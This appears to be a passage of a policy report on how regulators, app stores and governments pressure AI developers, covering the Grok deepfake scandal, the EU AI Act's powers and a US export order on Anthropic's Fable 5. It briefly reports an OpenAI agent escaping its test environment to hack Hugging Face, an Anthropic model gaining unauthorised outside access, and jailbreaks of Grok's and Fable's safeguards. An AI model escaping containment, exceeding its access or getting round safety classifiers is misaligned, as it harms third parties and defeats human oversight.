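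No court or regulator is publicly known to have ordered the deletion of a frontier model. In its 2023 copyright complaint, the New York Times asked the court to order OpenAI's models destroyed. In a joint opinion in December 2024, European privacy authorities agreed that they could order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model if milder measures were not enough. The Munich ruling may help claimants in Germany because it treated memorised lyrics as copies, which gives a court reason to look at the model itself.

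A judge would still hesitate to order the deletion of a frontier model. Everalbum's models depended heavily on its users' photos, whereas one newspaper or author contributes a very small part of a frontier model's training data. Deletion could also disrupt millions of users who had done nothing wrong. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order against that developer cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

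The threat of deletion could still be worth more to claimants than damages, since replacing a model might take months and cost the developer much of its income. They would probably drop the threat in return for a larger payment, as any claimant with a financial loss might. If the developer had to delete the model, it could train another on lawfully bought data and release it with the same safeguards.

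## App stores and national blocks: Grok in January 2026

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT came from a single regulator and led to an age check within a month. In January 2026, regulators in several countries, three US senators and Apple all pressed xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from turning photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Within weeks, xAI added restrictions that reduced the number of such images on X but did not end them. It is only partly clear which outsider prompted which change.

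### Three million images in eleven days

Grok answers users on the social network X, which was then part of xAI. On 29 December 2025 X launched a feature that edited pictures on request. A user could reply to somebody else's photograph with an instruction such as "remove her clothes", and Grok would post the result publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

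The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, estimated the scale from a sample. It took 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 were sexualised. Scaled up, that gives

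(12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million,

or about 190 a minute for eleven days.

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. That estimate is less certain, because age is easy to misjudge from a picture and, even if the sample was random, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or establish who had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show adults who requested the edits themselves. The New York Times (2026) gave a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, an average of at least 200,000 a day.

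### The restrictions on X

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain how it protects British users |
| 8–9 | X limits Grok's image feature to paying users |
| 9 | Three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
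| 14 | California opens an investigation, and X announces new restrictions |
| 16 | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 | The Philippines lifts its block, and Malaysian officials meet the company |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation into X |
| 30 | Apple tells the senators what it has done |

Charging for the feature made its users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still use it to make images of strangers undressed. The senators complained that X was only making users pay for it, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*.

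The changes of 14 January went further. X said that the Grok account would refuse, even for subscribers, to edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis or other "revealing clothing". X also stopped users from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement. X's wording covered the Grok account and Grok inside X. xAI also offered Grok as a separate phone app, and Apple was still not satisfied with that app.

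### Apple's private warnings

Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján argued that Apple and Google had promised users a safer place to get apps and were breaking their own rules. The press release from Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, contrasts the companies' inaction over Grok with how quickly they removed apps that let people report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

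Apple said nothing in public, and its reply to the senators was not known until NBC News obtained it in April. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines, which prohibit offensive content, and told their developers to produce a moderation plan. It rejected an update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After reviewing new versions of both apps, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that xAI had to make further changes "or the app could be removed from the App Store". After more discussion, Apple had approved a later version by 30 January, the date of the letter.

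Apple had most of what an outsider needs to enforce a safety demand. Its guidelines gave it the right to refuse apps, its reviewers could try the app themselves, and iPhone owners in most countries can't easily install apps from anywhere else. Removal would have taken some time to hurt xAI, because a removed app normally stays on phones that already have it. But xAI could not have updated the app or reached new iPhone users through it, which would have hurt the company much more than making the changes.

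Apple's approval of an app does not guarantee that the app will keep behaving the same way. Grok generates images on xAI's servers, so xAI could loosen its safeguards after approval without sending Apple a new version. Apple would have to keep testing the app to notice.

Apple may also have been reluctant to carry out its threat to remove Grok. A private warning avoided a public fight with Musk, whose company xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT in the App Store. Removing Grok would have given xAI another complaint to take to court.

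Much less is known about what Google did. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* reported in April that neither Google nor the senators had published a reply from the company. Google may have pressed xAI privately, as Apple did, or done nothing. Its record is consistent with either, since it removed Parler in 2021 but kept DeepSeek's app in 2025 despite the Berlin commissioner's report.

In May 2026 a coalition of 55 American civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition, said the companies' app stores offered dozens of these apps.

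### What the three countries accepted

Indonesia's initial findings were that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic edits of Indonesian residents' photographs. According to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026), Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards, and said its block would last until effective ones were in place. Neither country's condition included a test that Grok had to pass, such as a maximum number of failures per thousand attempts.

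The three countries then checked xAI's safeguards in different ways, and the Philippines did the most. Its cybercrime centre and telecommunications regulator led a technical assessment, and an official told ContentAsia (*Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*, 2026) that they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. The block lasted only five days, which was long enough to try many prompts but not to see how the safeguards would hold up once users started looking for ways round them.

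Malaysia's regulator met company representatives on 21 January and lifted its block within days. It cited "confirmation" that X had taken additional safety measures, but did not make clear who had confirmed this. Engadget's headline, *Malaysia lifts ban on Grok after taking X at its word*, implies that the confirmation came from X itself. The regulator promised to keep monitoring the service. Indonesia restored access based on commitments X made in a letter.

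These governments gave up leverage by lifting the blocks quickly. xAI then had less reason to improve the safeguards further, although each government could block Grok again. Keeping the blocks in place, however, would have continued to restrict people in all three countries who used Grok for ordinary purposes.

### Whether Grok stopped making the images

The restrictions probably made a large difference to what appeared on X. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* reports that when NBC News looked again in April, it found far fewer sexualised deepfakes there, but Grok could still make similar images, and some users had changed their prompts to get around the safeguards. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in Reuters' tests, Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users explicitly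 said the subjects had not consented.

That is a serious failure because a user who says that the subject objects has made the problem clear, unlike users whose prompts are hard to classify because they hide their purpose. xAI says it strictly prohibits such images and uses prompt filters, continuous monitoring and frequent model updates to prevent them.

X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January, the day after the new restrictions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image often remained accessible to anyone with its direct URL. Outsiders who get a developer to change its model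 still have to deal separately with the images it has already made.

### Which pressure produced which change

News outlets have credited different outsiders with the changes to Grok. MacRumors calls Apple the "instigator", and The Next Web thinks Apple's letter explains the restrictions xAI announced in January. A news report on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*, says instead that the company "changed tack under pressure from European regulators". None of them cites an explanation from xAI.

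X began charging for the feature before any country had blocked Grok and before Ofcom opened its formal investigation, so neither could have caused the change. A regulator's request may have prompted it, since it came within a day of Ofcom's deadline for an explanation, when Malaysia and others were also making demands. Bad publicity may also have prompted it.

By 14 January, there were too many pressures on Grok to separate their effects. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it a few days before, Ofcom had opened its case on the 12th, and California announced its own on the 14th. Apple's first complaint may also have come earlier, but no date for it is public. One restriction applied only where the images were illegal, which is weak evidence that it was a response to governments, because Apple's ban on offensive content applies regardless of local law. The worldwide restriction on editing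 could have been a response to either governments or Apple.

The Philippine block and the European Commission's investigation both came after the 14 January restrictions, so neither can have caused them, though the Commission had criticised Grok earlier. The blocks did bring X into talks with the three governments, but the "additional" measures that satisfied Malaysia may have been the ones X had already announced.

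Apple has the strongest claim to have caused the later changes in the separate Grok app. It rejected a specific version, warned of the consequences if xAI did not improve the app, and later approved a different version. This is Apple's own account, written to senators who had accused it of doing nothing, and it does not establish how much safer the approved version was. Apple might not have acted if governments and the press had been silent. According to 9to5Mac, Apple told the senators that it had contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage.

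### The British and European cases

The investigations have moved far more slowly than Apple did. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a platform must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to do this up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom 2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

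Ofcom is investigating X as a social network. On 3 February it decided that xAI, the developer, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Ofcom could therefore examine images that Grok posted on X, but had less power over the same model in its standalone app.

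Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices. By October they had found that people who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it. This is the clearest link between Ofcom and a change at X, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October Ofcom paused the child-protection part of the case to focus on illegal content. It had not yet issued even a provisional finding against X. It promised another update before the end of the year.

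Ofcom has asked for stronger powers. It can currently seek a blocking order only while a breach continues, so a company can avoid one by fixing the problem or temporarily withdrawing from Britain. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that going through the courts does not allow "particularly speedy action". In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim measures itself.

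The European Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes an investigation into whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a report before launching them. X's own documents may count against it, since Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In early December 2026 the Commission had still not decided the case. That week an EU ban on AI tools that make fake nudes began to apply under the AI Act, and Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed new rules more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

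The American government has made enforcement riskier. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate DSA case about its blue checkmarks. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X there, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that Europe had a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens. A large fine over Grok would probably bring the same reaction from the US government.

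### Blocking and free speech

Musk called the British government "fascist" and accused it of trying to stifle free speech. A more careful objection is that blocking Grok also stops people from using it to write, argue and look things up. A government that can block a chatbot over its images might next use the same technical means to block it over its answers about politics.

Ofcom replies that it is "not a censor". It does not tell platforms which posts to remove, and British law does not require them to restrict what people in other countries see. A court must approve any block and find it proportionate. But Ofcom accepts that blocking a site would be a significant step because it would affect access to information. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, defended her country's block by calling non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity.

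Few people would defend a right to publish a sexualised picture of somebody else's child, so the reply is strong about the images themselves, but it is a weaker defence of blocking all of Grok to stop one feature. Apple's demand mostly avoided this problem because xAI could meet it by changing how the app handled images, without taking anything else away from users. A government could make a similarly narrow demand and block the product only if the developer refused. Malaysia came close by sending notices first, though it gave xAI only days to respond.

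### A harm that anyone could see

Outsiders could act quickly because Grok's harmful images were posted publicly. The CCDH could estimate their number from public posts alone, and a reporter could check a promised fix by typing a prompt. Sharing such images was also already illegal in many places, so regulators only had to argue about what X should have done, not whether the images were harmful.

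Most safety practices are much harder to judge from outside. An app reviewer cannot see whether a developer protects its model's weights from theft, or what it does with a more capable unreleased model. Testing whether a chatbot will help with biological weapons takes specialists, who could not safely publish the worst answers as evidence. An app store, like a cloud provider, could ask for an evaluator's certificate, but the guidelines Apple applied to Grok concerned offensive content.

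The British and European laws do regulate one practice inside the company, since both require X to assess risks before making major changes to its service. If X had done this properly in December 2025, it might have tested the editing feature on photographs of real people before millions could use it. X could restrict a feature within days of a complaint, but regulators need longer to prove that it failed to assess the risk beforehand, because they must obtain its records and give it a chance to respond. Both regulators have had the case since January, and neither has ruled on that point.

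## Access to the European market: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI developers, including how they test and secure a model and what they do about the risks they find, whereas the laws that Britain and the EU have used over Grok mainly regulate X as a platform. The Act's duties apply to developers anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, which has about 450 million people. The duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines and, in extreme cases, by taking a model off the market.

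### Which models count

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread through the many products built on those models.

Regulators can't measure that risk directly before people use a model, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer with 30,000 H100s would pass that threshold in less than ten days. Every current frontier model therefore qualifies, along with some much older ones.

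A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can amend the criteria as technology changes, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for instance because it is highly autonomous. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

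### What their developers must do

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model.
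3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

No public chip licence or air permit has required anything like the first two requirements from a developer. But the article does not specify which tests to run or what level of risk is too high. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills much of that gap.

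### What a signatory promises to write down

A developer that follows the Code can rely on it to show compliance with the Act. One that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a third on safety and security, meant for developers of models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, and signatories record most of what they do to meet them in two documents. The first is a company-wide Safety and Security Framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework sets out what triggers an evaluation, which risks the developer looks for and how it will reduce them, and the developer must have it ready before release. The second is a Model Report, in which the developer explains to the AI Office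 how it applied the framework to one model. Signatories also promise to name the people responsible for each risk, give them enough resources, publish summaries of both documents where necessary and promote a "healthy risk culture", in the words quoted by LexBlog.

Every signatory has to consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also requires developers to file a first incident report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people or property.

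The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) could become stricter over time because it states that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless the developer can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. For example, if Google finds a better way to test whether a model can help someone build bioweapons, OpenAI will have a harder time defending the old test.

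Each developer still proposes its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge that line, but the two sides may argue for months over whether the evidence is good enough.

### The Commission's powers

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It states the purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so | The information was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
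| 93 | Request risk reduction, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to respond |

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing a request to provide information, give access to its model or take a measure, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

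The first point of Article 93 lets the Commission tell developers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover paperwork and the appointment of an EU representative, but it omits Article 55, on systemic risk. To demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model under Article 92 and find "serious and substantiated concern". The point on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such requirement. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching Article 55, so this omission probably affects the order of steps more than the outcome.

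The Commission has an unusually broad right to inspect models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules adopted in July, allows it to demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The Commission can ask for the results of a safety test and then repeat it, while a cloud provider can only guess whether its customer ran one. The rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before opening a case, if the matter is urgent and there appears to have been an infringement. This power is much like the one Ofcom has asked for.

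A developer under investigation can offer specific changes, which the Commission can then make binding. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct to end an investigation. Under the AI Act, such commitments are the closest tool to conditional supply, because the developer keeps its customers by addressing a named risk.

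The EU amended the Act just before these powers took effect, and the changes came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They delayed rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later, but not the duties on frontier models or the power to enforce them. They also gave the AI Office sole oversight of products whose maker also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, so one office can now examine both ChatGPT and the model inside it.

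### The first requests

Security incidents in summer 2026 gave the new powers an early test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both developers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

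On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv she wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a second request, but not a first.

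On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

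By early December 2026 the European Commission had not publicly fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### Who signed, and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The article also reports that "X" signed only the safety and security chapter, but the signatory was xAI, which owned X at the time and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the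 Act.

xAI's signature is a reason not to read too much into the list. It accepted the safety chapter about five months before Grok began undressing people in photographs. The chapter concentrates on catastrophes, so a signatory could take it seriously and still miss that danger, but a company with two or three people on its safety team was poorly placed to carry out ten commitments of any kind.

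Refusing to sign the code of practice puts a developer at a disadvantage, though so far a small one. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, and Christoph notes that non-signatories can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. Meta has the same legal duties as its rivals whether or not it signs.

### New practices and old ones

Much of what signatories now send to the EU existed before the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Each framework described which dangerous abilities the company would test for and what it would do if it found them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that evaluates frontier models, draws mainly on the EU chapter, but also on the common elements of developers' existing policies and on a Californian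 law, SB 53. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, so when one of them revises its framework, it is hard to tell which government it is trying to satisfy.

Reporting to a regulator is newer. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report with the Commission over the Hugging Face hack, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems, but it was in contact with the AI Office about it. The law is vague about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé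 un incident de sécurité*.

Developers have also given European officials more access to their models, though not only because of the AI Act. In spring 2026 the EU wanted to see Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic offered the cybersecurity agency access before then (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission's upcoming powers may have contributed to that decision,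 and so may OpenAI's offer, which made Anthropic look uncooperative.

None of this shows that a developer ran a new safety test, strengthened a safeguard or delayed a release because of Article 55. Some may have done so without the public knowing, because developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

### Products kept out of Europe

Developers have held products back from the EU, but the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was using Europeans' posts for training under privacy law. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU until 2025 because of a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Anthropic chose the restrictions on Mythos, which also applied outside Europe.

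No developer has publicly withheld a frontier model from the EU to avoid the Act's safety duties. This is consistent with compliance costing little for companies that already test their models. A developer would also have reason not to announce such a decision, because it would be admitting that it didn't want a regulator to see its safety work.

### The fine and the market

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. The largest fine it could face in 2026 is

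3% × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion.

Christoph, writing in May, put the figure at more than €9 billion. Alphabet earns about 29 per cent of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and does not publish a figure for the EU. If half of that comes from the EU, leaving altogether would cost it

14.5% × $403 billion ≈ $58 billion a year,

almost five times the maximum fine. But Alphabet would not have to leave altogether. Most of that money comes from advertising, which it could keep if it withdrew only its Gemini models. The fine counts the whole company's turnover, while withdrawal costs only what the models earn. If Gemini brought in $4 billion a year in the EU, a purely illustrative figure, the maximum fine would equal three years of that income.

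OpenAI and Anthropic are in the opposite position because most of their revenue comes from their models. If the EU provides over 3 per cent of such a company's revenue, as it surely does, leaving the EU would cost the company more than the maximum fine within a year. The fine is also smaller than it looks for a company growing this fast, because Article 101 uses the turnover of the preceding financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, 3 per cent of last year's turnover is 1 per cent of this year's. A developer might accept a fine of that size to release a model a month early, so OpenAI and Anthropic should worry more about the power to restrict or withdraw a model than about the fine.

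### Models that nobody outside has used yet

Both of the summer's incidents happened while developers were testing their models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that stage. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, a developer could use a powerful new model on its own projects for months, and the AI Office would have no authority over it until the developer wanted to sell it.

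The other side can point to Article 55, which refers to risks from a model's "development" as well as its use. *Recital 115*, one of the Act's explanatory notes (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), similarly calls for a report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

The two readings can be partly reconciled. Article 55 could require a developer to review the development risks of a model it later sells, but not those of a model it only uses internally. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. No case on this question has reached the Court of Justice, which has the final say.

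The doubt matters because a model can do harm before release, as one did to Hugging Face, and because an unreleased model may be the developer's most capable. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, so the Commission can at least ask them about risks before release. It would have much less leverage over a developer that kept its best model in-house indefinitely, since the developer would have no European sales of that model to lose.

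### Will the Commission use its powers?

The AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must check whether they have had a contract with any developer in the previous year, and many of the best evaluators work for developers.

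American pressure may be a bigger obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that President Trump has threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules. American criticism grew after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. For similar reasons, the Netherlands has been reluctant to use its control of lithography. The Commission still went ahead with the Google fine, which suggests that it will accept some retaliation. Taking ChatGPT or Claude away from European businesses would be a much larger step, and those businesses would be the first to complain. European officials also spent months asking for access to Mythos, a model they considered dangerous, so they could use it to defend their own networks.

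The EU also wants its own AI industry. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked it to suspend parts of the Act for two years. It partly agreed in the 2026 amendments, but only for the high-risk uses that concern thousands of ordinary businesses. Mistral still has to follow the rules for frontier models, as other developers do.

Industry critics object that those rules slow releases in Europe and favor developers with large legal departments. Christoph worries that the Act may produce documents that satisfy the law but contain little information about safety. Researchers and campaigners who wrote to the Commission before August partly shared that worry and urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve".

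Defenders of the AI Act have a good answer on jurisdiction, because the Commission itself enforces the duties on general-purpose models in all 27 EU countries. Italy's privacy regulator, by contrast, lost its case against OpenAI because Ireland had jurisdiction. The defenders' answer on speed is weaker, since enforcement can take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and issued a fine two years later. A frontier developer replaces its leading model several times in two years, so a fine that late would punish the company for a model it had already retired. Interim measures and binding commitments could work while the model is still in use, but the Commission has not yet tried either on a frontier developer.

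## The US export order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter that took two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for more than two weeks. The United States has no law like the AI Act that lets a regulator withdraw a model, but the letter had much the same effect in one evening. Before Fable returned, Anthropic had changed its safeguards and government testers had examined the change. This is the clearest case so far of an outsider changing a frontier developer's safety practices by withholding something the developer needed, which here was permission to serve its customers.

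| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them off |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
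| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### What Amazon found

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

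Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block ambiguous requests, such as finding flaws in a program, as well as clearly dangerous ones. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a class of harmful behaviour.

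Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud and owns part of Anthropic, tested Fable in the week of its release. They found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other developers' models worried him too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on two people familiar with Amazon. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear who started the exchange, as Fortune (2026) noted. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)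 reports that at least five other companies called officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

Amazon gave information about Fable to people with the authority to act. It is not known to have used its own leverage as a cloud provider, for example by threatening to stop selling the model.

### The order of 12 June

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further explanation.

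The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice the government had also used to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

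Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The letter therefore covered foreign customers in Chicago as well as Paris, and it covered many of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Its older models stayed online.

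### Eighteen days of restrictions

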